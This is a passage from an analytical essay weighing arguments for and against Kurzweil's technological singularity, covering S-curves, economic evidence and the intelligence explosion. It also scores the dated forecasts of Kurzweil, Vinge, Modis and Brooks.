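While *p* is small, 1 − *p* is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. Later, the shrinking room below the ceiling slows growth and produces an S-curve. The S-curve always equals 1 − *p* times the exponential that matches it at the start, so the percentage by which it falls below that exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling reached.

| Share of the ceiling reached | How far the S-curve lies below the exponential | Years to the halfway point, if growth began by doubling every two years |
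|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 13 |
| 10% | 10% | 6 |
| 25% | 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The two curves therefore look the same in early data, since the scatter of real measurements hides a gap of 10 percent. The gap is even harder to see on Kurzweil's chart of computing speed, which covers about fourteen powers of ten for the twentieth century. A factor of two takes up about 2 percent of the chart's height, so a technology halfway to its ceiling could still appear to be on the straight line.

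The same mathematics weakens Modis's argument, because data that can't distinguish the curves can't locate the ceiling either. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) estimates the ceiling from past cases. Modis noted that US oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a chip all began to matter greatly to society at between 7 and 13 percent of their ceilings, so anything that has just become important should have at most a fourteenfold increase left. But he also admitted that the moment when growth begins to matter is subjective, and his own fits for world population gave a ceiling of about 9 billion from twentieth-century data and 1.75 trillion from data since the time of Christ.

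He predicted at most an eightfold increase for microchips from 2012. Intel's Poulson processor, which he cited as evidence of the slowdown, had 3.1 billion transistors. Ten years later Apple sold a processor with 114 billion, about 37 times as many, on two joined chips. His S-curve for internet users also levelled off far too early. He did better with AIDS, where a curve fitted to data up to 1988 correctly showed deaths levelling off at about 2.3 percent of all US deaths. The method can work, but its users can't know in advance whether the ceiling is right.

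Kurzweil's reply appears after Modis's chapter in the collection by Eden and colleagues. He protested that he had made the same point about S-curves himself, and that growth in calculations per second per dollar had not slowed as one technology replaced another. He dismissed Modis's figures on car accidents, AIDS and economic output because none of these is an information technology. This objection was fair for car accidents but less so for economic output, since Kurzweil's own book had charted US output as an exponential.

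Kurzweil also thinks the final limit on computing power is extremely far away. Tyler Emerson, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, defended this view in the comments on John Q's *Singularity draft review* (2005). He cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that one kilogram of matter could perform about 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Japan was then planning a supercomputer capable of 10¹⁶, which would have to double in speed about 113 times to reach that limit. However, cost, energy or lack of demand could stop growth long before then. Emerson also said that such trends are of limited use for predicting when the singularity will come.

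The reply that new technologies replace old ones is better than the reply that the ceiling is distant, because this replacement has happened. Modis (2011), in *There will be no singularity*, answered that slow periods separate one S-curve from the next. He also argued that the small S-curves together form a large one, and that product generations get shorter as the large curve nears its top. Versions of Windows began to replace each other faster after Windows XP, and he concluded from this that the technology was at least two-thirds exhausted. Kurzweil would instead take a faster succession of products as a sign of acceleration.

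Modis had a stronger argument against the double exponential, on which Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends. He pointed out that it appears only when Kurzweil divides performance by price. If both follow S-curves, the ratio can easily grow more slowly than an ordinary exponential.

The exponential curve predicted the next cosmic milestone around 2009 and several more by 2021, while the S-curve predicted the next one for about 2033. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis later judged that none of the three milestones the exponential predicted by 2018 had occurred. That judgement depends on what he accepts as a milestone, and someone else might include the rise of neural networks. He suggests that the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and related fields, which would place those advances between Kurzweil's two dates.

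Vinge replied to Modis in the same collection that the critical question is how much computing and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far. An S-curve prevents a singularity only if it levels off below that point, and none of Modis's fits show that it does.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011 that software would progress too slowly for a singularity by 2045, whatever happened to hardware. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* identifies three ways to get the software in their argument: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these in time. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to speed up enormously, but they thought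 it tends to slow down, because the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the "complexity brake". They also pointed out that AI programs remained brittle, since a program that played chess superbly could do nothing else.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book, since the article cited only an essay from 2001. He argued that the brain's design must be simpler than its wiring, because the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, far too few to specify a hundred trillion connections one by one. He concluded that much of the brain must repeat simple patterns. He also denied that software stands still, citing a planning problem on which better algorithms had increased speed by a factor of 43,000 in fifteen years,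 while faster processors had contributed a factor of 1,000.

Another reply, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011), questioned the need to understand the brain, arguing that scanning would let people simulate systems they don't understand. Later progress supported this general point, although it came from training neural networks, not from scanning brains. The developers of the largest networks still can't explain much of what happens inside them, yet a single network can write programs, translate and solve mathematical problems. Recent AI has weakened the claim that intelligent software must wait for a science of cognition more than it has any of the sceptics' other arguments. Allen and Greaves were right to doubt Kurzweil's timetable for brain models, but that timetable turned out to matter less than either side thought.

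Their article also had little effect on people who had already rejected Kurzweil's dates. In a LessWrong discussion of it titled *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, one commenter joked that more people there believed in the God of the Bible than in Kurzweil's schedule.

### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its roughly two dozen members were established AI researchers, including Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975.

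The chairs' interim report, published that August, recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. Even so, the panel wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce surprises. Some members also asked researchers to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely and to study different forms of it. The panel proposed explaining to the public why scientists were not worried about the more radical outcomes.

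Eden and colleagues reprinted the report with replies by Vinge and the AI researcher Itamar Arel. The report is good evidence of what leading researchers believed in 2009, but it contains few arguments that could persuade someone who disagreed. Some in the field had become less comfortable by May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and many other researchers signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Fisher and Severini open their study with this episode.

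The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh gave the arguments that the panel's report lacked. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI between 2046 and 2056, at most eleven years after Kurzweil's date for the singularity. But he doubted that a machine able to redesign itself would then become exponentially more intelligent.

Walsh began with two quibbles. The first was that exponential growth never reaches infinity. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, had already answered that "singularity" refers to a black hole's event horizon, not to infinity. His second quibble is harder to answer. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and nobody has established the right scale for intelligence. Whether intelligence "explodes" therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

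Walsh adapted one of his six arguments from Vinge, who had remarked that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Walsh argued that speed alone doesn't make a mind more intelligent, and that people also need years of experience. But he granted that faster computers let AI learn more quickly from more data, and this has turned out to matter a great deal. Unlike a dog that thinks faster, a neural network can gain new abilities when the extra speed is used to train it.

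Walsh also saw no reason why the human level of intelligence should be a tipping point. Intelligence ranges from cockroaches through mice to people, and people vary widely. Defenders of the singularity answer that humans are the only animals able to design new intelligence. Walsh replied that this assumes people are intelligent enough to build a machine that could start the process, which is what the defenders need to prove. He is right that the human level has no special status in itself, but the threshold defenders need is the ability to do AI research, wherever that lies on the scale.

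One of the strongest arguments, in Walsh's view, was that doing a task well is different from improving one's ability to do it. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had greatly improved speech recognition, but people, not speech recognisers, had improved deep learning itself, with much effort. Humans similarly learn particular skills far more easily than they learn to learn.

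This argument was stronger in 2016 than it is now, because AI research consists largely of programming and mathematics, which are now among the tasks AI does best. Chalmers had anticipated this with his version of the explosion based on programming ability. AI still can't redesign itself unaided. In July 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Researchers quoted in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagreed because AI couldn't yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter. A system that can't do either may still speed up research considerably by helping engineers build its successor.

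Walsh's fourth argument is that improvements may shrink from one generation to the next, a possibility that Chalmers's proportionality thesis rules out. He uses Allen's complexity brake to argue that the problems might also get harder faster than the machines get better. Gains can be large for years before they shrink, so impressive AI systems don't refute this argument.

The last two arguments concern absolute limits. Physics limits every machine, and intelligence might have its own limits, just as brain size seems to limit how many relationships a primate can maintain (100 to 250 for humans). Walsh admitted that such a limit could be far above the human level, but thought it could also be close. Computational complexity sets another kind of limit. Trying every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ steps, so a computer twice as fast can handle only one more choice in the same time.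 This will also be true of future machines. But Walsh noted that people face the same limit and get around it with shortcuts. A machine therefore needs only better shortcuts to surpass them.

The philosopher David Thorstad developed similar doubts at length in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that an intelligence explosion requires a growth rate that very few processes maintain, so its defenders need strong evidence for it. Good ideas become harder to find, and hardware runs into limits of energy and money. Bottlenecks also limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI instantly did nine-tenths of the work in a project and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go only ten times faster.

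Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. Leading chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but nobody thinks computers became that much more intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

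Walsh's quibble about scales applies to this last finding. In the usual chess rating system, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and 800 points means a hundred to one. A player whose rating rises by the same amount every year therefore improves linearly in points but exponentially in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks doesn't depend on the scale, and it is the stronger one.

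Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue the other side in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They accept that ideas get harder to find, but argue that AI that does the research can still speed up its own progress, as long as doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. They consider this plausible, although a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent it.

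### What the economists measured

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how quickly research gets harder by dividing the growth rate of productivity by the number of researchers producing it. This ratio, which they call research productivity, has halved about every 13 years in the United States, so the country has had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate. Moore's law followed the same pattern, with each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip taking more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

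These results contradict Kurzweil's mathematical model, in which constant spending on computers is enough for exponential growth. Bloom and his co-authors found that chipmakers needed a rapidly growing research effort to sustain plain exponential growth, so the curve could flatten if companies stopped adding researchers.

The same figures can also support an explosion, because the outcome depends on how much harder research gets with each advance in technology. Suppose research productivity is proportional to *A*^(−β), where *A* is the level of technology. Transistor density grew by about 35 percent a year while research productivity fell by about 7 percent, so β is about 0.2. If computers do the research, so that research effort grows in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(1−β), or *A*^0.8, and rises as technology improves. For the economy as a whole, β is about 3,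 so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(−2) and falls as technology improves.

No one yet knows which of the two cases AI research resembles. Even in chipmaking, the first calculation would apply fully only if computers replaced factories and test equipment as well as researchers' thinking. The evidence from Bloom and his co-authors therefore weakens the claim that a feedback loop must lead to an explosion, but it doesn't rule out an explosion.

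William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, searched economic statistics for signs of explosive growth. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) uses a model in which growth accelerates without limit if computers and software can easily substitute for labour and other inputs. In that case, productivity growth should be speeding up, owners of capital should be receiving a growing share of income, and computers and software should make up a growing share of capital. Most of his tests were negative. Some indicators were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that they would take about a century to reach the required level.

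Nordhaus's data predate the spread of chatbots, but growth didn't speed up in the next few years either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* found no clear increase in US growth between 2002 and 2024. The economy grew by more than 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil conceded a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book and argued that official statistics miss much of the value of free digital products. The figures count against his expectation that growth would already be rising. They are weaker evidence about 2029 or 2045, because an economy could grow normally until machines reached the human level and then speed up.

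In a 2005 review posted as John Q, the Australian economist John Quiggin took seriously only the part of Kurzweil's case based on Moore's law. Computing had advanced quickly, he wrote, but much of the rest of life had not, and the average American spent more time in the car than a generation earlier. The outcome would depend on whether digital technology took over one industry after another and brought its own growth rate with it, as it had in communications, where progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to about 70 percent. Otherwise, cheaper computing might simply make the same tasks almost free while the rest of the economy carried on as before.

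The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more of it people buy when the price falls. Suppose the price halves every two years for twenty years. With an elasticity of 1.5, spending on computing grows 32-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it shrinks to a thirty-second of its original level. It stays the same only if the elasticity is exactly 1. Quiggin called this a knife-edge and thought the real value was slightly above 1. He suggested it might stay there because steady improvement in problems such as weather forecasting requires exponentially more computing. He was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but thought even a small probability of such growth was worth planning for.

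Quiggin republished the review in October 2026 in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), adding the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", though the old review contains no argument for that number. He was more cautious six weeks later in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), where he wrote that AI will take over the economy if superintelligent agents become a reality. Otherwise it may transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, in which case investors will lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He found this second outcome "a bit more plausible" because spending on AI seemed to be levelling off, but added that nobody could be sure.

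His argument has held up better than most through the advances of 2026 because it never depended on what AI couldn't do. Even a machine that proves difficult theorems won't speed up the whole economy if people have only a limited use for theorems. But demand for computing could rise sharply if AI learned to do most kinds of work, so its elasticity over the past two decades is a poor guide to that case.

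### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the fullest recent case for slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their case rests on a similar distinction between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Each happens at its own speed, and a breakthrough in methods can take many years to affect how people work. The essay compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades.

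Their main historical example is the electric factory. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor brought little benefit at first. Productivity rose only after owners redesigned whole factories and retrained workers, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow AI's adoption further in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators demand evidence. They also point out that the number of people who have tried a technology is a poor measure of how much they use it. In one 2024 survey, about 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

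They also reject the idea that intelligence is a scale on which machines overtake people. They focus instead on power, meaning the ability to change the world, and people have always used tools to increase their power. They expect people to keep control of AI and much of human work to become supervising AI systems.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor told critics, who often took "normal" to mean unimportant, that normal technologies can have large and unpredictable effects. Later that year they wrote an article with some of their main opponents, who had produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would soon pass most existing tests but might still fail at everyday tasks. They also agreed that AI short of a strong form of AGI would be a normal technology, and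 that strong AGI would not be one if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They therefore disagreed mainly about whether strong AGI would arrive soon.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected methods to improve faster than adoption, so better models alone can't refute them. The scenario in *AI 2027* avoids their argument because an intelligence explosion requires only AI laboratories, not hospitals or factories, to adopt AI quickly. These laboratories build the tools themselves and have few regulators to satisfy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that more research doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. The number of AI papers had been doubling in less than two years, yet the two saw researchers crowding around the same popular ideas.

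## How the dated predictions of both sides turned out

It is too early to say who was right about *AI 2027*, but many older predictions have reached their dates. Kurzweil's are the easiest to check, because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) makes specific claims about computers, medicine, schools and roads in 2009 and 2019. Published scores for his predictions range from 7 to 94 percent, so the results depend as much on the scoring method as on the predictions.

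### Two audits of Kurzweil's 1999 book

Stuart Armstrong, whose study with Sotala covered 95 predictions about AI, wanted to check Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 without relying on one person's judgement. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split them into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false.

A companion post with the same title, *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), gives the rules the volunteers followed. They allowed Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011. They did not give him the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous statements, but they did not mark down obvious ones, so "Computers will get faster" would have counted as true. Each volunteer worked through the list in a different random order. One rated all 172 statements and another rated only ten. The volunteers produced 531 ratings in total, of which 42 percent were true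 or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false.

A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher. Of its 204 ratings, 30 percent were true or weakly true and 57 percent were false or weakly false. These volunteers could choose which statements to rate, and Armstrong did not give them the first group's instruction to judge each statement separately from its neighbours. Some may have marked a statement down because the sentence before it had failed, which would explain part of the gap between the groups.

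Kurzweil's own figures are far higher. According to IEEE Spectrum, in early 2010 he counted 108 predictions in the book and called 89 "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a few years. Together these make up 94 percent. He later counted 127 of 147 as correct, or 86 percent, including 12 that were a year or two off. Without the near misses, the two figures fall to 82 and 78 percent, still about twice what the friendlier group of volunteers found. Armstrong called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

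In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers, 24 of whom rated every statement, produced 3,078 ratings. After rounding, the ratings were 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false, according to Slashdot, which mistakenly described these figures as shares of Kurzweil's predictions.

The difference matters because the volunteers often disagreed. A 2022 post, *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, combined their ratings for each statement, where 1 meant true and 5 meant false.

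| A statement counts as true if | Statements out of 105 |
|---|---|
| its mean rating is below 1.5 | 3 |
| its median rating is 1 | 6 |
| its mean rating is below 2 | 8 |
| its most common rating is 1 | 14 |

At the other end, 32 statements had a mean of 4.5 or more. The 12 percent figure means that an average volunteer considered about 12 or 13 of the 105 statements true, though the volunteers didn't agree on which ones. Dan Luu, the engineer whose criticism prompted the recount, thought the figure meaningless because some volunteers had skipped statements. But most had skipped none, and the result stayed the same when Armstrong removed the four who had.

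By any of these counts, Kurzweil did worse for 2019 than for 2009. Two of his predictions, that most teaching and most business meetings would take place at a distance, were false in 2019 but came true a few months later because of the pandemic. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* instructed volunteers to ignore this change. The technology for remote meetings had existed for years, but people hadn't wanted to use it that much, and such preferences can't be predicted from a curve of computing power.

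### Why the scores differ so much

Luu scored a different list, the Wikipedia one that Diamandis had cited to support the 86 percent figure, and found 7 percent of its predictions accurate.

| Scorer | Predictions | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 about 2009 | 94%, including near misses |
| Kurzweil | 147 since the 1990s | 86%, including near misses |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% of ratings at least weakly true |
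| Youtopia volunteers | The same statements | 30% of ratings at least weakly true |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% of ratings at least weakly true |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

Much of the spread in scores comes from how each scorer divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the claim about local roads true. That gives Kurzweil one out of two if the claims are counted separately, but a failure if they are counted as one prediction. Anyone would have expected local roads to stay conventional anyway.

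The investor Nathan Benaich scores the previous year's predictions in his annual *State of AI Report*. Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them to count as true. By that rule, two of the ten predictions in the previous report came true, five came partly true and three failed. Benaich's score is therefore 20 percent if partial successes count for nothing and 70 percent if they count in full.

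Vague wording also makes predictions hard to score. Kurzweil predicted that cochlear implants would be "very effective" and "widely used" by 2019. More volunteers rated this "true" than anything else, but enough chose "false" or "weakly false" to pull the mean rating to about 2.5. Kurzweil interprets his predictions leniently when he scores them himself. He defended a prediction about eyeglasses that project images into the eye by arguing that some such devices existed and that he had never said they would be common. He had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009 and insisted that they were, but IEEE Spectrum cites a 2008 market survey that expected them to make up only about 25 percent of the memory market and 6 percent of other chips by 2015.

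Some successes were also easy. The statement about 2019 that the volunteers rated highest was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong defended it because many people in 1999 expected utopian changes, and he gave Kurzweil real credit for the second-highest, that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. Kurzweil's 1990 forecast of a public internet, which his admirers often cite, was right but described the spread of something that already existed. By 1987 the French were using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers, and about 40 online services in the United States had 750,000 customers.

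The predictions also tend to succeed or fail together. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements about 2019, all of which they rated false and all of which concerned virtual reality or images projected into the eye. A commenter on the first audit pointed out that a forecaster could turn Moore's law into one prediction or into dozens, about laptops, supercomputers and so on. If the outcomes of *n* predictions have an average correlation of *r*, their success rate is about as informative as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent predictions. With 105 predictions and an average correlation of only 0.1, that is about nine independent predictions.

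Finally, nobody knows what a normal score would be. Armstrong wrote that even 30 percent was far better than chance. When a reader asked what the chance rate was, the reply was that this was a subjective impression, because predictions this varied have no clear base rate. Another reader suggested comparing the predictions with those in a 1998 book by a self-described psychic, who expected a cure for most cancers by 2008. The book would have provided a control group, though an easy one to outperform.

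### Comparing Kurzweil with other forecasters

Holden Karnofsky, the former critic of the Singularity Institute, wanted a better comparison, so he asked the research firm Arb to score the non-fiction predictions of three science fiction writers, most of them made at least thirty years ahead (Karnofsky, 2022, *The track record of futurists seems fine*). He picked Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their stories, not for the accuracy of their predictions. Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35 percent. Karnofsky thought Asimov's successes were impressive and Heinlein's mostly obvious, such as his prediction that there would be no time travel.

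Karnofsky called Kurzweil's record "mediocre" to "fine", too aggressive overall but with some notable successes. Luu objected that Karnofsky had counted "weakly true" predictions as true, although a prediction that is only weakly true is false as written. Luu's standard is fair for someone who promotes precise dates, but too strict for long-range forecasts in general. Someone who predicted in 1960 that an unlikely event would happen in 2010 would be wrong if it happened in 2011, but would still have known something valuable.

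Luu also compared Kurzweil with other forecasters. Among the futurists on a Wikipedia list, the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10 percent. The programmer Steve Yegge got 50 percent, and the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his public bets. Luu concluded that good forecasters know their subject in detail and study their own mistakes, while bad ones apply one or two big ideas to everything. But he chose Yegge and Caplan from memory after everyone on the list had done badly. Yegge mostly looked five to ten years ahead, at his own industry, and Caplan mostly bet against other people's unlikely claims. Such predictions are easier, so the gap between 7 and 50 percent partly reflects the difficulty of the questions.

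Even professional judges disagree about whether old forecasts came true. According to Open Philanthropy, panellists reviewing *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, differed greatly over how many of its forecasts had come true. They gave a high rating to the forecast that lasers would have many uses and the lowest to the forecast of human hibernation.

### Hardware failed and software did better

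A pattern in Kurzweil's predictions matters more for 2029 than the overall percentages. He expected that by 2009 each person would wear a dozen or more computers embedded in jewellery and clothing, and cars would steer themselves along intelligent highways. By 2019 he expected computers to use three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes and virtual reality to include a convincing sense of touch. None of these predictions came true on time.

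Kurzweil's claims about software look better. A reader who commented on the first audit after 2019 noticed that many of them had come true only in the previous few years, including speech recognition, live captions and translation apps that work in ordinary conversation. Kurzweil had also predicted that massively parallel neural networks would be widely used, at a time when few experts would have agreed. The reader doubted that anyone could have inferred these successes from the language software of 1999. They support Kurzweil's general claim that cheap computing would make intelligent software possible, although he expected much of that software to come from copying the brain.

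Some readers suggested that Kurzweil gets the order of events right but the pace wrong. If everything takes ten years longer than he says, human-level AI comes in 2039 instead of 2029, and if everything takes twice as long, counting from 1999, it comes in 2059. But the delays varied. They were longest where people had to manufacture new devices, test them on bodies or persuade the public to wear them, and human-level AI in his sense requires none of these.

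Kurzweil has kept the date for human-level AI that he gave in 1999, but he has pushed back his forecasts about ageing. In 2001 he wrote that "within ten years", by 2011, medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. He claimed that it was then adding almost half a year annually, while Luu found 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029. In June 2026 he said that ageing could stop being a one-way process within about a decade (Hopewell, 2026, *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*). The date has receded by about 25 years in 25 years, the same pattern Bostrom found in early AI forecasts.

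### The bet on 2029

Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, staked $20,000 on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet that none would. If he is right, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group; otherwise it goes to Kurzweil's own foundation.

*Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a prediction market, quotes the bet's demanding rules. Three judges each spend two hours interviewing each of four candidates (three people and the computer) by text message, for a total of 24 hours. The judges must not know the human candidates, even by reputation. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as high for humanness as two of the three people.

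Kurzweil has applied a strict standard to his own prediction. In 2014, the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil rejected the claim and published a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot. He expected a long period of doubtful claims before a convincing one.

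Much stronger claims came later. *AGI When?*, another prediction market, describes an experiment in which participants took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to act like one. That is well above the 50 percent expected from guessing, but each conversation lasted five minutes, and a judge with two hours has far more chances to find something odd. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that people still disagree about whether language models have passed the test and what a pass would show.

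The bet is still open, and Kurzweil can't win until somebody holds the trial. Barnett (2020) put the question to the forecasting site Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and the estimated probability was 85 percent in October 2025. Forecasters with no stake in the bet had come to favour Kurzweil's side, though their forecast doesn't prove him right.

His newer definition, expertise in thousands of fields combined in one machine, has no agreed test. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. According to Lee, Benaich's latest report has the same problem, because its last prediction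 is just "AGI 2027".

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 can't be judged yet, with three years left. It is now one of his more plausible dated predictions, although critics long considered it one of the wildest. By his account, most of the AI experts at Stanford in 2000 expected the same milestone to take a hundred years, and their estimate now looks likely to be off by much more than his.

### Vinge's range and Modis's ceiling

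Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, though few people in 1993 expected AI so soon. The 2030 limit is still four years away. In the same paper he also predicted, more loosely, that it would arrive within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023.

A forecast that gives a range of years can become less likely before the range ends. Vinge gave no probabilities, but suppose he had meant a 10 percent chance before 2005, 80 percent spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030, and 10 percent later or never. Once 2026 ends without an arrival, only four of the 26 years are left, and they hold about 12 of the original 80 points. Set against the 10 points for "later or never", that makes the chance of arrival by 2030 about 55 percent, down from 90 percent at the start,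 because of the passing years alone. Anyone who is more confident than that today needs evidence from recent AI. Such evidence exists, but Vinge's calculation from hardware trends didn't include it.

Other early predictions failed outright. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before 2001, and Yudkowsky set targets of 2005 and 2010. Henry Adams's deadline for infinite progress, which Fisher and Severini give as 2025 at the latest, has also passed.

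Critics of the singularity made dated predictions too. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the United States and expected it to level off near 72 percent of the population, but it has passed 90 percent. This should have been an easy case for his method, because a share of the population can't exceed 100 percent, so the estimated ceiling could be too low by at most a factor of 1.39. It was too low by a factor of at least 1.25. If an S-curve can misjudge a ceiling this badly when the possible error is so small, it deserves little trust as a guide to computing power, whose physical limits are many orders of magnitude away.

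### Rodney Brooks's yearly scorecard

The sceptic with the best-documented record is Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. In others, he gave a latest year or wrote "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

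Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that the predictions have held up well but that he was "a little too optimistic". In a mid-year update, Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, settled seven more ahead of their dates:

- Six were "no earlier than" predictions that he considers safe. For example, electric cars won't reach 30 percent of US sales before 2027, since their share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent. No robot will be ready to help old people in and out of bed before 2028.
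- The seventh said that space tourists would be making short flights more than once a week by 2026. He got that one wrong, because one company was still building new vehicles and the other had paused its programme to work on a moon lander.

That leaves 19 predictions open, none of them due before 2030. Brooks's record is good, but the form of his predictions helps him. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" fails only if something arrives before then. Most technologies arrive late, so a forecaster who makes many such predictions will score well without knowing when anything will happen. Kurzweil's predictions carried the opposite risk, that a technology would arrive late. A fair comparison would also count the latest years Brooks gave, which have been less accurate.

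Brooks also has to interpret his own words. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off anywhere they liked in a major US city before 2032. Waymo, a sister company of Google, appears to offer such a service already. Brooks replies that the cars depend on remote staff, who can tell a car what to do when it gets stuck, and on gig workers, who close doors that passengers have left open. He puts such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing". His point about remote staff is accurate and important, but his reply resembles Kurzweil's defence of his prediction about eyeglasses. However, Brooks explains his reasoning in public every year and sometimes rules against himself. He now counts services like Waymo's when judging his prediction that driverless taxis won't reach 50 big cities before 2028, which makes that prediction more likely to fail.

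Brooks's predictions about AI software have been less informative. In 2018 he expected the "next big thing" beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts this as a success because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, became famous in 2023, though he admits he didn't foresee what the thing would be. But these models are a form of deep learning. As he explains in the same scorecard, engineers build them from the same kind of networks with many more layers. On a literal reading, the prediction hasn't come true yet. He also expected a conversational agent with long-term memory to be on sale by 2025, and now says he was too optimistic because the models still lack a proper memory of past events.

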